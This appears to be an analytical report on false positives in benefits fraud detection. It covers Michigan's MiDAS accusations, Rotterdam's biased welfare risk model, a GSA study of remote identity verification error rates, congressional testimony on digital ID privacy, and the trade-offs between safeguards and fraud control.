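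The department made a larger mistake of this kind than the suspension during the pandemic, when it disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, mostly because it had not received or processed identity documents in time. Each field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1 percent of callers reached a member of staff. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned the department's decision in 78 percent of cases. That makes at least 156,000 wrongful disqualifications. The real number is probably much higher, since few honest people appealed, but it is less than 78 percent of 3.4 million, because criminals rarely appeal.

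The analyst's office estimates that even in normal years, wrongful denials of all kinds keep $500 million to $1 billion from eligible Californians. It thinks fraud in the state's ordinary program may have been as low as $100 million during the pandemic, although the department's own estimate was $1.3 billion. Fraud may be low partly because the checks are strict. But an agency that counts only the fraud it prevents will miss the benefits it wrongly denies, which may be the larger sum.

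### Accusations by fixed rules and by machine learning

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than holding payments. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided on its own whether claimants had committed fraud. By August 2015 MiDAS had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found that 93 percent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, that rate applies to decisions that no person had reviewed. The precision of those decisions was therefore about 7 percent, but this doesn't show what share of honest claimants MiDAS accused.

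Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state also fined the people MiDAS accused, and that nobody double-checked the decisions first. Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt after the state garnished their wages and seized their tax refunds. The courts approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began, and it covers only about 3,000 people.

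MiDAS appears to have used fixed rules, though some news headlines have called it AI. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by a free-market think tank, cites an audit that mentions "rules established in MiDAS". Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. A better model wouldn't have fixed the missing data, but a person reviewing the file might have noticed the gap.

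From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to score welfare recipients and choose whom to investigate. The model weighed 315 pieces of information about each person. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and Wired later obtained the model and tested it on invented recipients. They reported in 2023 that it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. The city had already stopped using it after critical outside reviews.

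Rotterdam's model had learned from the city's past investigations. If caseworkers had looked harder at some groups, they would have found more violations there, and the model would have learned to treat membership of those groups as a sign of fraud. A high score led to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty, so staff could still clear an innocent person, but being investigated is a burden, and the model imposed it unequally.

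Michigan's fixed rules probably did more damage than Rotterdam's more advanced trained model because the state acted on their results without review. But with machine learning, it is more likely than with fixed rules that nobody will know language or parenthood affects the score until somebody tests for it.

### Who fails a remote identity check

The debit-card study found no clear fall in benefits to ordinary cardholders after states adopted identity verification, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. Tests on people known to be honest give clearer evidence. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products for GSA, the agency that runs Login.gov. GSA recruited 3,991 people, who used their own phones to photograph their ID and take a selfie once for each product,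 in random order. They didn't learn the results.

The researchers gave the products code names and tested whether each one treated people equally by age, gender, race and skin tone. For each product, they used bootstrap sampling, as PRAC did with Social Security numbers, to estimate how much groups' rejection rates could vary by chance, and set a range around the product's average accordingly. They called a product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside that range.

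| Product | Honest users rejected | Range for equal treatment | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

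Even the best product rejected one honest person in ten, and Hedgehog rejected more than half. The equity results are weaker evidence because the ranges are so wide that Badger could have rejected one group three times as often as another and still passed. Three products besides Dingo came close to the upper limit for people with the darkest skin, a group of only 576.

These rates probably understate the problem for benefits claimants. Everyone in the study had a phone with a camera, and the researchers excluded people who gave up partway through. The results also leave out how many forgeries each product caught, so Marmot might have rejected fewer honest people by being more lenient with everyone. Readers can't match the results to companies, although Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that a privacy document for the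 study lists TransUnion, Socure and Jumio among others.

Blind people can have trouble taking the selfie. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) analyzed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people who are blind or have low vision about proving their identity to government agencies. They found that people struggled to photograph documents and complete liveness checks, and often had to ask for help. The helper then has access to Social Security numbers and passwords, so a check meant to prevent identity theft can make it easier. Some offices had kiosks that blind people couldn't use, and some made them say their Social Security numbers aloud. The posts and interviews can't show how common these problems are, since people are more likely to write about a bad experience.

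An in-person counter is still the obvious alternative for people who fail online, and it needn't be very expensive. Seeing all of a state's 20,000 weekly claimants would take nearly 100 clerks, but if only the 10.5 percent who fail online need a visit, ten are enough. Distance may be the bigger obstacle. Oommen and Sharma cite an analysis of Social Security offices which found that in 35 states, more than 10 percent of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office. About 8 million older Americans have a condition that makes travel difficult.

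### The claim that 92 percent pass automatically

Burris told Congress that more than 92 percent of legitimate applicants pass through the new student aid screening automatically. His company, Socure, helped build the system, and he doesn't explain how anyone established which applicants were legitimate. An impostor the system missed could count as a legitimate applicant who passed.

If the figure is right, it supports checking only risky applicants. Suppose 1,000,000 honest students apply and 80,000 don't pass automatically. If all 80,000 then take a camera check that rejects 10.5 percent, as the best product in the GSA study did, it will reject 8,400, or 0.8 percent of all honest applicants. Giving everyone the camera check would reject 105,000. The 8,400 estimate could be too low, because the department rejects the applicants it considers riskiest without offering them the camera check,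 or too high, because some of the 80,000 may need no further check.

Even when a system works for most people, the rest can face a serious problem. A California state audit found that ID.me's identity checks let the unemployment agency process more than 90 percent of applications automatically but were a barrier to many legitimate applicants, LAist (2021) reported. Burris acknowledges that young people, recent immigrants, rural residents and people without stable housing are often missing from the credit files that many verification companies rely on. He presents broader data as the solution but does not say who makes up the other 8 percent.

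He also says that in some of the riskiest populations, Socure's models catch up to 99 percent of fraud while verifying as many as 98 percent of legitimate applicants. These are the best results and may not come from the same population. If 2 percent of claims were fraudulent, even a detector that achieved both rates would flag about as many legitimate claims as fraudulent ones.

The Education Department expects "the vast majority" of rejected student aid forms to be fraudulent. Melanie Storey, president of the financial aid administrators' association NASFAA, pressed the department for numbers, according to NASFAA's *Education Department Launches New FAFSA Fraud Prevention Tool*. Colleges could help supply them, since they have to verify any admitted or enrolled student who asks. But Federal Student Aid says a college has no obligation to an applicant it has not admitted. A student who wants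 to know about aid before choosing a college could therefore have nobody to appeal to.

### Privacy objections and safeguards

Some objections to identity checks concern people who pass them. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued to Congress in July 2026 that once people can prove their identity with a tap on a phone, shops and websites will start to demand it, leading to a "checkpoint society" (Stanley, 2026, *Testimony of Jay Stanley*). He added that, depending on the design, the state that issues a digital license could learn about every bar, clinic and benefits office where its holder uses it. About one in ten Americans has no smartphone, including more than a fifth of those over 65, so a digital ID that is optional in law but necessary in practice would shut many people out of benefits.

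He doesn't reject digital ID altogether, and he sees the privacy advantage of letting holders share only selected details. But he objects that the licenses many states are adopting don't guarantee such protections.

The other dispute at the hearing was over continuous checking. Burris wants agencies to keep evaluating accounts after enrollment, using data about devices and behavior as well as documents and faces. The subcommittee's chairman, Pete Sessions, also urged agencies to consider it, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud fuels debate over continuous identity verification*. The case for it is strongest where thieves take over existing claims. Stanley objects that behavioral data can reveal far more than fraud. For example, researchers have used mouse movements to screen for Parkinson's disease. He also warns that people wrongly flagged by an opaque risk score will struggle to contest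 it. The software could flag a claimant with a tremor as suspicious and also expose their illness.

He is less convincing on how much fraud there is to prevent. He points out that 82 percent of the improper payments that agencies reported for 2025 were overpayments, and says that identity proofing can't prevent those because the recipients were entitled to something. But the Congressional Research Service found that agencies attribute a large amount of overpayments to problems with identity data. He also says that overpayments, adjusted for inflation, are about where they were before the pandemic. That is evidence against a sudden wave of fraud, though the figures can miss well-made false claims.

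The witnesses agreed on more safeguards than their disagreement suggests, and most would cost little in fraud control.

| Safeguard | Proposed by | Possible cost in fraud control |
|---|---|---|
| In-person route, with physical ID accepted | Stanley | Staff time, and some thieves will send an accomplice |
| A clear way to correct errors | Maimon | Some impostors will use it |
| Limits on how long agencies and companies keep data | Stanley, Maimon | Agencies may delete evidence before anyone discovers a theft |
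| Logs of who looked at the data | Maimon | Very little |
| No tracking of where people show a digital ID | Stanley | Very little |
| Independent testing across demographic groups | Burris | The cost of the tests |

The most difficult trade-off is how long to keep data. GSA made the companies in its study delete participants' data within 24 hours, so companies can verify people without storing their images for long. But an agency that deletes selfies after a day can't catch one man applying under 50 names. It could keep them for the 26 weeks that a claim can usually last and let staff use them only to find duplicates, but victims who discover a theft years later would then have less evidence.

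Appeals protect only people who know about them and have the time to use them. The Legislative Analyst's Office therefore recommends that the state auditor examine a sample of denials. If the auditor chose the sample at random, the agency could estimate its false positive rate without relying on who appeals, just as it can estimate undetected fraud from a random audit of paid claims.

### Whether attackers gain when agencies loosen checks

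Suppose the agency in the first example responds to complaints by flagging fewer claims, and its false positive rate falls from 3 to 1 percent and its recall from 90 to 75 percent. It wrongly flags 19,600 fewer honest people, which is worth $9.8 million at $500 each, but misses another 3,000 fraudulent claims. Paying all of those claims loses $30 million if the benefit is $10,000, but only $900,000 if it is a $300 grant. Attackers gain in both cases, but the public is worse off only with the large benefit.

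The pandemic is the best evidence that criminals exploit looser checks on a large scale, but states relaxed their controls then to pay people faster, not because they had accused the wrong people. A closer parallel is the Social Security Administration, which in early 2025 stopped verifying identity by phone for many services. It sent people who couldn't verify online to its offices while it was closing some of those offices. After protests it exempted applicants for disability benefits, Supplemental Security Income and Medicare, according to Oommen and Sharma, who don't report whether fraud rose afterward.

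Michigan was not lenient for long, if it ever was. In December 2022 its unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had not paid the claims in nearly 80 percent of them, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. Many of those claims were probably fraudulent, but honest claimants were waiting too.

Criminals can also pressure an agency without beating its checks. If they overwhelm its reviewers with bad claims, officials may release held claims in bulk to clear the backlog. An agency can resist this pressure by keeping extra reviewers available for surges and by first releasing claims it can confirm through wage records or a visit.

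Agencies could drop some checks with almost no benefit to criminals. California's unemployment agency sends about 40 percent of applications to staff for manual processing, partly because of small mismatches such as a middle initial where the driver's license has a full middle name. A thief who has bought a complete set of stolen details can copy the name exactly, so this rule mostly delays honest people. Michigan, by contrast, mistakenly skipped human review of accusations against real people, many of whom had a dispute over their own claims. Adding that review would not have given impostors a new way to get benefits.
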